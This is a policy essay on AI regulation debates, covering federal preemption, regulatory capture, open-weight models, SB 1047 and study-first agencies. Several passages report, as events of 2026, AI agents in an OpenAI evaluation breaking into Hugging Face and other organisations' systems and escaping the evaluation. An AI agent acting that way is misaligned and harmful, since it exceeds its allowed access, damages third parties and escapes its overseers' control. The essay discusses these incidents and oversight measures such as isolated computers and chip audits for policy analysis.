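A better argument for federal law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict state can in effect set the rule for everyone else. People in Texas cannot vote out California's legislators. This is a good reason for Congress to write the rules for frontier models, but only if it does write some. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the March framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, and it asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency. If Congress removed state rules and liability without adding federal duties, developers would have no binding rules in any state.

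Alan Butler, a lawyer who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposes that Congress match the strongest protections the states have adopted. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary principle that federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both. The revised FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements that states could exceed but not weaken. Minimum requirements leave some of the patchwork in place, although strict ones give states less reason to add to it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, opposed a separate proposal to freeze state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

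Attempts to remove state AI laws without replacing them have done badly in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. The administration has had more success by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on notice.

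Relying on existing regulators can also create a patchwork. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain's 2021 AI strategy acknowledged that leaving AI to each industry's regulator could produce contradictory approaches and overlapping duties. A single rule on developers would partly address that problem.

### Officials who know less than the industry

Musk argued for review by rival laboratories partly by claiming that officials cannot judge frontier models. An expert interviewed in early 2024 for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* described a blunter version of this argument. The expert said that executives who oppose regulation tend to dismiss outside experts as out of date and to praise "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it.

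Ignorant officials may block a safe model, approve a dangerous one, or leave good laws unenforced. Another interviewee said that Facebook's housing advertisements had broken rules against racial discrimination for years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. This is a reason for officials to gain more expertise even if Congress never passes a law on AI.

How much expertise officials need depends on the rule. Someone must understand a model deeply to decide whether it is safe to release, but an ordinary civil servant can check whether a company reported an incident on time or published a required plan. With an independent audit, officials need to know enough to judge the auditor. Licensing requires the most expertise, because officials would have to decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release.

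Companies have also helped create this ignorance among officials. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts raised what Wei and colleagues call information management, which usually means withholding facts about AI systems or how developers build them. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company that withholds such facts cannot fairly use officials' ignorance as an argument against having to disclose them.

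The White House accepts part of this reply. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they consult developers. But the framework opposes a new rulemaking agency, so it would help the government understand frontier models while providing little oversight of them. Opponents of heavy regulation also have another reason to want knowledgeable officials. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme rules.

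Officials who lack expertise usually ask the people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that most AI experts work for the dominant companies, which are not neutral. Building expertise inside government takes time, and until that is done, any regulator will depend heavily on the firms it regulates.

### Large firms and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay, using an old story about the ban on alcohol in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal drink. In his view, the Baptists of the AI debate were sincere believers in AI risk, and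 the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a small cartel from start-ups and open-source competitors.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper the same year that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. He considered licensing an especially bad idea. His argument differs a little from Andreessen's because it does not require any supporters of regulation to be sincere.

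The simplest way a rule can protect large firms is by imposing fixed costs, which are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose an established developer earns $1 billion a year in profit, which would fall to $900 million if a newcomer entered the market. The newcomer could expect a profit of $30 million a year. A rule that costs every developer $40 million a year would keep the newcomer out. The established firm would pay $40 million but avoid losing $100 million, leaving it $60 million a year better off than with no rule.

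If the law exempts small developers, the newcomer still enters the market. The established firm then makes $860 million, $40 million less than with no rule, and no longer has a selfish reason to want the law. This is why the revenue thresholds in the state laws matter so much to the capture argument. They don't answer it completely, because a small company might train a dangerous model, and a legislature that removes the exemption to prevent this would impose the fixed cost on new laboratories again. One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that the problem was serious at the frontier, where a training run can cost a billion dollars, a far greater barrier than paperwork.

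A company can also influence policy by agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials regard as the problem and which solutions they consider. Experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary safety policies could set the agenda for regulation, and Anthropic's did help to inform laws in California and New York. This is not always harmful, since the company may have had a good idea. The risk is that legislators turn a firm's existing practices into law, so that only its competitors have to change.

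Companies can use their control of information in a similar way. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. He compared debating them on those terms to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Officials may then have to accept the companies' figures, and groups with moral or political concerns drop out of the debate.

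Groups other than AI firms could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because AI threatens the interests of many established groups, including lawyers, the media, universities and the healthcare industry. Those groups could press a regulator, in the name of safety, to protect them from competition. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the regulator's powers to catastrophic harms and leaving the effects of AI on jobs to other laws, although a narrow agency may try to widen its remit later.

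### Evidence on capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so it can mean weak rules as well as strict ones. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with specialists in AI policy, mostly in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

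Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. These views are evidence against the idea that strict rules are the main danger, but they are only the opinions of a small group that included no one from the developers. One of the three who discussed competition thought that AI companies were not trying to build legal barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully, a reason that is much weaker now.

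A more recent study examined what companies submit in public. US agencies usually have to invite written comments before they issue a rule, and must consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short and duplicate submissions. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against hand-labelled examples, and compared types of commenter while allowing for comment length.

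Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Businesses mostly cited websites. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of the cases in which an organisation cited its own work, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, although that comparison is exploratory.

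Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. But a company's greatest advantage is unpublished knowledge of its own systems, which a count of citations cannot measure, and companies can also make their case in private meetings that require no filings. The study did not test whether the comments changed any rule.

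*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, calls capture an emergency. It lists 27 ways capture can happen and finds 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it harms the national interest. This method shows how often reporters describe such tactics, but not how often the tactics succeed, and the paper says that it does not try to measure the extent of capture. A company may also benefit from a claim that is true, so the cost objection has to be judged on the costs, whoever makes it.

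### The White House and the 2026 elections

The administration's opposition to a Utah bill suggests that concern for small firms was not its main reason for opposing state laws. Fiefia's bill applied to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate.

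Opponents of regulation also spent heavily on the November elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates. It had raised $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its advertisements discussed subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

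NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Leading the Future's best-known success was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman later cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

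Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised before the election, according to Scripps News. Andreessen could cite this as proof that an established developer is paying for regulation that would protect it. But the founders and investors behind Leading the Future also have interests, and it is hard for either side to buy the law it wants when both have a well-funded group.

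Supporters of a federal law need majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those points. Money spent on delay therefore goes further than money spent on passing a self-serving rule, which supports the fear of weak regulation that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expressed. Voters may push for stronger regulation, though. Two-thirds of voters in the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites thought AI would do society more harm than good, and some candidates who had received money from Leading the Future came out in favour of safeguards.

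### Objections to every rule and objections to bad ones

The cost objection applies to every binding rule, but reporting and disclosure cost little relative to a frontier developer's budget. The objection becomes serious when a rule makes developers wait. The China objection then adds to it, because a national limit on speed doesn't bind Chinese developers, however well legislators write it. Only an agreement that covers those developers would solve this problem.

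Congress could fix most of the patchwork problem with one good law and protect small firms with a coverage threshold, so these objections count against particular bills. It is less clear whether the risk of regulatory capture counts only against particular bills, because no design removes the influence of rich companies. A licensing agency gives them more to influence than one that publishes incident reports. But a legislature that leaves the industry unregulated may also have been captured, so the risk is a better reason to limit officials' discretion and make lobbying public than to have no rules.

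The objection that governments lack expertise is strongest against rules that require officials to judge models now. Governments can hire and train experts, but a licensing agency that opened before it had them would depend on the developers to explain the models it was licensing.

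## What do advocates of open research object?

Many academics, non-profit groups and small companies want developers to publish the weights of their models so that anyone can study, run and change them. Like the industry, they worry about regulatory capture. They also object that a developer that has published its weights cannot obey some of the rules that a company like OpenAI can, so a law written with large companies in mind could end open release as a side effect.

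### What people gain from published weights

Researchers need weights to look inside a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list research on safety, security and how models reach their answers as work that depends on weights. Published weights also let one team repeat another's experiment years later, which is impossible once a company has retired a closed model. Some studies, such as one that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, need a model without safety filters. But tracing a model's bias back to its training data also requires the data, which few open developers publish.

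Open-weight models appeal to small firms mostly because of price and control. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November 2026 on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb told investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers can also keep confidential records away from the developer.

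Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues on behalf of countries without a frontier developer. In a speech to a United Nations audience, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that a handful of American and Chinese companies could come to filter most of what people learn about the world. Most countries cannot afford to build a competitive language model, but they could adapt a shared one to their own languages and values. LeCun supports Project Tapestry, in which participants train one model together by exchanging parameters while each keeps its data at home. Groups from India, Japan, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and several European countries came to its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. He described only a plan and a list of partners, so it is too early to know whether such a model could match the leading closed ones.

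### How one rule affects open and closed models differently

An open-weight model is impossible to recall, and it is also hard to monitor because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, its developer does not see what other people do with their copies. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The table shows how this affects some common duties.

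| Duty | Developer that keeps the weights | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Can comply | Can comply |
| Test before release | Can comply, and can fix later what the tests missed | Can comply, but cannot fix copies that others hold |
| Report incidents | Can search its own records of use | Often learns of an incident only if someone tells it |
| Prevent misuse | Can block a user or add a filter | Can add safeguards, which users can remove |
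| Shut the model down | Can switch off the service | Can stop only the copies it runs itself |

If a legislature imposed the last two duties without adjusting them, it would in effect ban open release. Cloud companies that host open models for customers know which models they are running and could help the developer monitor them, but nobody can monitor a person who runs a model at home.

### Should the law govern uses and leave research alone?

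"Do not regulate research and development," LeCun told a British parliamentary group in January 2026, according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He wanted rules for deployed systems that might seriously affect people's rights. He made a similar argument to *Wired* in 2023, saying that companies using AI in fields such as medicine would already have to follow those fields' strict rules, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

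Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, develops the reasoning more fully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and has no effect until someone connects it to a system that can act, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He also argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a computer, a pen or a model, safe against every possible user. The law usually punishes the person who misuses such a tool and leaves the maker alone. Howard would therefore regulate high-risk applications, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and directly secure that infrastructure, such as the machines that print DNA.

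Regulating uses of AI has a practical advantage over regulating its developers. A law on how hospitals may use AI applies equally whether the model came from California or Beijing, and it doesn't restrict a university laboratory until its work reaches patients.

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into this scheme, because the agents were running in an OpenAI evaluation, which most people would call research, and no customer was using them. Computer-crime law would not easily cover the break-in either, since it usually depends on what a person intended.

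Howard could answer that running an agent with internet access is a use, whoever runs it. His later essay *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) replaces "usage" and "development" with "deployment" and "release", and its definition of deployment includes deployment inside a company. Under that definition, a law could cover OpenAI's evaluation, but it would then also cover part of the research and development that LeCun wants left alone.

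Training has also changed since 2023. Developers now let models use software tools while they are still learning, and Lehane lists stronger monitoring of "tool-enabled training" among OpenAI's new safeguards. He asks for a law requiring a developer to notify the victim promptly when one of its models breaks through another organisation's security "during development or evaluation". A legislature could regulate experiments in which a model can affect other people's systems, and leave alone published papers, theory and models with no connection to the outside world.

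Theft raises a similar difficulty, because someone can steal a model before anyone uses it. Howard expects people to use blackmail and bribery to copy model weights, and concludes that restrictions are futile. That follows only if better security would neither reduce nor delay successful thefts.

### Would licensing concentrate power?

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence, so a government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, which would become harder each year as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given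 standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and too many people could afford one for any agency to police. They thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

They also expected licensing to make several dangers worse by leaving only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of products built on one model would share its security flaws. If a screening model marked down a job applicant, every employer that used it could reject that person. These companies would decide what chatbots may talk about, and could sway public opinion. They would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss critics as outsiders who had never worked with such models.

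Both complaints could be right, because a rule that criminals and hostile states ignored could still shut out the universities and start-ups that obeyed it. How much weight the argument deserves then depends on how useful a delay of a few years would be. If governments and companies used that time to fix vulnerable software and prepare for biological attacks, the delay could justify a good deal of inconvenience.

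Howard argues that if AI turns out to be an ordinary useful technology, licensing is unnecessary, and at worst protects a few firms from competition. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing gives it to a few companies, and the officials who grant the licences might become the most powerful group in the world. Everyone else would try to copy or steal the models. He would rather give everybody full access because he thinks most people would use AI to create and to protect.

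Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, organised a similar public statement in October 2023, just before the first international summit on AI safety. The signatories, who included LeCun and Ng, admitted that people could abuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

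Equal access protects people only where defence is about as easy as attack. In software it often is, since a defender with the same model can find a flaw and repair it first. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei named biology as the likely exception. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine would take years even with an emergency programme. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. Howard's dilemma also assumes that the licence creates the concentration, but the cost of training already limits the field to rich organisations. Open release by one of them is therefore more valuable to everybody else, and a rule against release would do more damage than requiring a licence to train.

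Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. By September 2026, according to Lehane, OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. This weakens the forecast as a reason to wait but does not disprove it.

Some doubts about licensing come from people with no particular attachment to openness. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA, found that its approval system fits frontier AI badly, in part because officials would struggle to define the product they were approving and because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Neither his argument nor those of Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan counts much against disclosure. Howard favours disclosure rules, which he compares to nutrition labels.

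### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose a six-step test for whether a particular open release is dangerous. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from making a model's weights public, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous germ adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. They apply the test to two misuses, one of which is the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

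1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups who target celebrities and people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
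3. Describe the existing defences. The software runs on ordinary computers and is already widespread, so efforts to stop people getting it achieve little. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit group coordinates removals across them.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict one particular person, and once they share that version, someone with no skill can use it. A closed developer can block such requests, whereas users of an open model can remove the block. Real people have already suffered from this.
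5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the extra risk. Some of these generators run on a phone, and nobody can recall them. Governments and websites can still act against versions made specifically for this purpose, and against the spread of the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the ones already in circulation, and offenders can move to anonymous or encrypted channels.

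The authors conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here and that defence is hard. A duty on developers of new general-purpose models would come too late, but a law against sharing the specialised versions could still reduce the harm.

The other misuse they tested was the automated search for software flaws. They found a low marginal risk because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, attackers already had good tools, and defenders could use the models too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift much as models improved. By 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations, so the assumption about the balance needs checking again. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were closed models, and their break-ins do not by themselves prove that open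 models add risk.

The paper applied its six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. It adds that an incomplete study may still be right. A lack of evidence of extra risk is a poor reason to assume there is none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

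Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of. It can also mislead if the baseline moves. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely than the models already available. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. A regulator could avoid this error by comparing new models with the technology of one fixed year.

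### Three replies

Supporters of regulation answer that coverage thresholds spare academic work. Figures in Kapoor and Narayanan's own essay support this. They cited Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. Even at the chips' theoretical peak, that would have been about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. But few academics train models near the frontier. They download models that large companies have trained, so a law that discouraged those companies from publishing their models would hurt academics even if it never applied to them.

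Another reply is staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to selected testers, then to the public through a service it controls, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that the risks of publishing some future models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then hold back the weights, at least at first, and look for other ways to share access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies wanting an antitrust exemption to cooperate against security threats should have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent evaluation.

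Staged release only delays the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights, so the tests have to cover what others might do to the model afterwards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger. This was also a marginal-risk comparison, although OpenAI ran it on its own product.

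Closed models usually reach a new ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before an open model has it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls such a period a "defenders window". Three months is long enough to repair many software flaws but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Governments would lose this time to prepare if an open model took the lead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open releases that surpass the best closed models.

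### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Musk supported, led both sides to argue over specific clauses. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li objected especially to the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which she thought would devastate open-source development.

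Willison (2024) quotes Howard as writing that the creator of a model cannot prevent every harmful use, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law made creators liable, Howard wrote, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could produce such tools. In his June 2024 essay, he added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely release the weights of important models, so a law aimed at release would barely affect them.

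Legislators changed the bill in response. The final version applied the shutdown duty only to models under the developer's control, which removed Li's main objection. It also made a company responsible for the result if it spent at least $10 million and used enough computing power to fine-tune someone else's model. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version, would cause or help cause mass casualties or comparable disasters.

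That clause was the main point of disagreement. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so a developer that published weights would have had to argue that the model was acceptably safe without safeguards. Opponents saw this as a ban on open release of the most advanced models. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so it is right to ask whether it is safe without its safeguards, and the clause would have stopped publication only if it was not. The opponents' better point was that a cautious company might hold back a harmless model because it could not predict what a court would call unreasonable.

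Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is close to LeCun's and Howard's view, though Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed the following year, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and they can do both after publishing a model's weights.

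### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Meta, long the leading American publisher of open-weight models, became more cautious about releasing them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones, but wrote in July 2025 that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun told the British parliamentary group that Meta had "lost ground" on openness. He also told his UN audience that he had failed to persuade Meta's leaders to take a major part in his plan for a shared global model.

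Meta nevertheless signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Hugging Face signed at the start, and OpenAI and Google joined later. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI.

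The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to pay for computing power and shared data, and to avoid "premature restrictions". Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips or computing services on which open models run, so they also have a commercial interest.

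Much of the American case for openness now rests on competition with China. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Howard and the head of Hugging Face support, counts at least five Chinese developers whose open models match or beat the best American open model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is currently a greater danger than any security risk from open models.

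Amodei did not sign the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on Chinese models would do little against criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and he acknowledged that it would shield Anthropic from competition. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he did want mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

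In September, Lehane set out OpenAI's position that federal rules for frontier developers should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He reasoned that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. In the same statement, he predicted that open models would "increasingly approach today's frontier". A rule that applied above a fixed level of capability would come to cover open models as they improved. If the rule covered only the most advanced models of the day, open models would be exempt for as long as they trailed, however dangerous they became. Lehane did not choose between these two kinds of rule.

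Amodei and the letter's signatories could probably agree on testing open models before release, but would find it harder to agree on what should happen when one fails. The developer of a closed model can add a filter, limit who uses the model and try again. Users can remove filters from an open model, so its developer would have to make the model less capable or keep the weights private.

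## Why create a body to study AI before writing rules?

Some supporters of regulation accept one of their opponents' main objections, that officials know too little about frontier models to write good rules for them. They propose a body that would study the industry before the government writes binding safety rules. Proposals differ in how much they would require of developers during the study.

### What Altman and Musk proposed

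Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) called on every government to regulate the development of AI that surpasses humans, which he thought was probably still decades away. He wanted a new American agency because he thought the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community". The agency would search worldwide for groups that seemed to be training such a system or getting significant help from one. It would also observe the companies known to be working on the technology, which would periodically show regulators what their systems could do but would not have to explain their methods.

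A company could demonstrate its AI's abilities to officials without giving away its trade secrets, so the duty would be light. But officials who saw only demonstrations would learn only about abilities the company knew of and chose to show.

Altman wanted government to do more than monitor AI development. Beyond a certain point, he suggested, it could require companies to work on computers with no outside connection, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let outsiders review some of the code. He expected these safeguards to catch only accidental errors and thought they would need a lot of research first.

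Musk wanted a regulator to begin by studying AI. At the governors' meeting in July 2017, he said that the federal government should set up a regulatory agency at once, and that it should quickly "gain insight" into the threat, according to GeekWire. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, told Musk he was surprised by the idea of regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Musk answered that the first job was to find out what was happening in the field, Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*.

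The oversight he had in mind for later would amount to licensing. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, he said regulators should tell all the companies to pause, and let them continue once the regulators were convinced that it was safe. He told the governors that some companies might threaten to leave the country, but he doubted reasonable rules would drive them out, since Boeing had stayed in the United States.

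Musk stated the proposal most clearly on Tesla's earnings call that August. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, prints his comments in full. He said that any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government" and that "insight is different from oversight". He wanted government to understand the industry first and then decide which rules would keep the public safe. He denied wanting to stop AI development. The words "at least" make insight a minimum, which even an opponent of binding rules could accept.

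In an April 2023 television interview quoted by KTVZ, Musk said an agency should begin with a group that seeks insight, then ask the industry's opinion, and then propose rules. Proposing rules is ordinary practice for American agencies. Musk would add the period of study and a consultation before officials draft anything. He also said in the interview that he would probably start an AI company, according to PYMNTS, so he expected to be among those consulted. Musk has since moved towards review by rival laboratories, while Altman's company moved towards voluntary arrangements and then back to mandatory rules.

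### Versions from law and policy research

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) comes closest to proposing a body that only studies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described a small commission of engineers working alongside experts in law and policy. It would pay for basic research, advise other agencies and legislators, submit briefs to courts in technical cases, and bring companies, academics and advocacy groups together. It would not make rules, at least at first, and he thought it "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement agency at that stage.

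Calo wrote about robots, but he included software such as share-trading programs. The novelist Cory Doctorow had objected that he could think of no legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo replied that robots act on the world physically, which changes who is liable when they fail. He added that even if Doctorow was right, the case for a commission might still stand, because computers increasingly act on the world without human involvement and few officials understood them. The second reply covers AI agents without bodies, such as those that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

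Calo conceded that existing bodies, including the White House science office and the federal standards institute, could do the job in theory, but he thought scattered expertise would make less sense as the technology grew more important. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, cited bureaucratic precedents as a reason to doubt his intention that the commission only advise. Calo partly concedes this, because he wanted the commission to be the core of an agency that could regulate in earnest if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting. That gives people who oppose any binding rule a reason to worry. Musk wanted the study so that rules could follow.

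In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) proposed a law that would give a new agency legal powers from the beginning. Developers could submit an AI system for certification, along with its code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win compensation. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable for any harm it caused, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but at a much greater legal risk.

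His proposal includes a way for the agency to learn, though it isn't strictly study-first. Developers could test uncertified systems without the heavier liability if they followed the agency's rules, which might forbid tests on networked computers or on machines that can affect the physical world. The agency would use the results in its certification decisions. Such rules would have applied to the OpenAI evaluation from which agents escaped in July 2026.

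Belfield expected requirements to progress in stages from notification to approval in advance, and this path covers more than training runs. The table shows how each of four early duties could grow as models become more capable and dangerous.

| Subject | Early duty | Possible later duty | Possible last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Notify the government before a frontier training run | Submit a risk assessment, perhaps with a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe | Wait for approval before starting |
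| Security | Describe the protections for training and for model weights | Meet fixed security standards | Take help from the state's security agencies against foreign governments |
| Computing power | Report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs | Give auditors anonymous reports on how the chips are used | Admit inspectors |
| Release | Share the results of the company's own safety tests | Let independent bodies test the model | Wait for a regulator's decision before release |

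Some of the later stages would give government a lot of information without exposing much of a company's work. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. To encourage companies to take part, the government could let only those that comply build up the huge stocks of advanced chips that frontier training needs.

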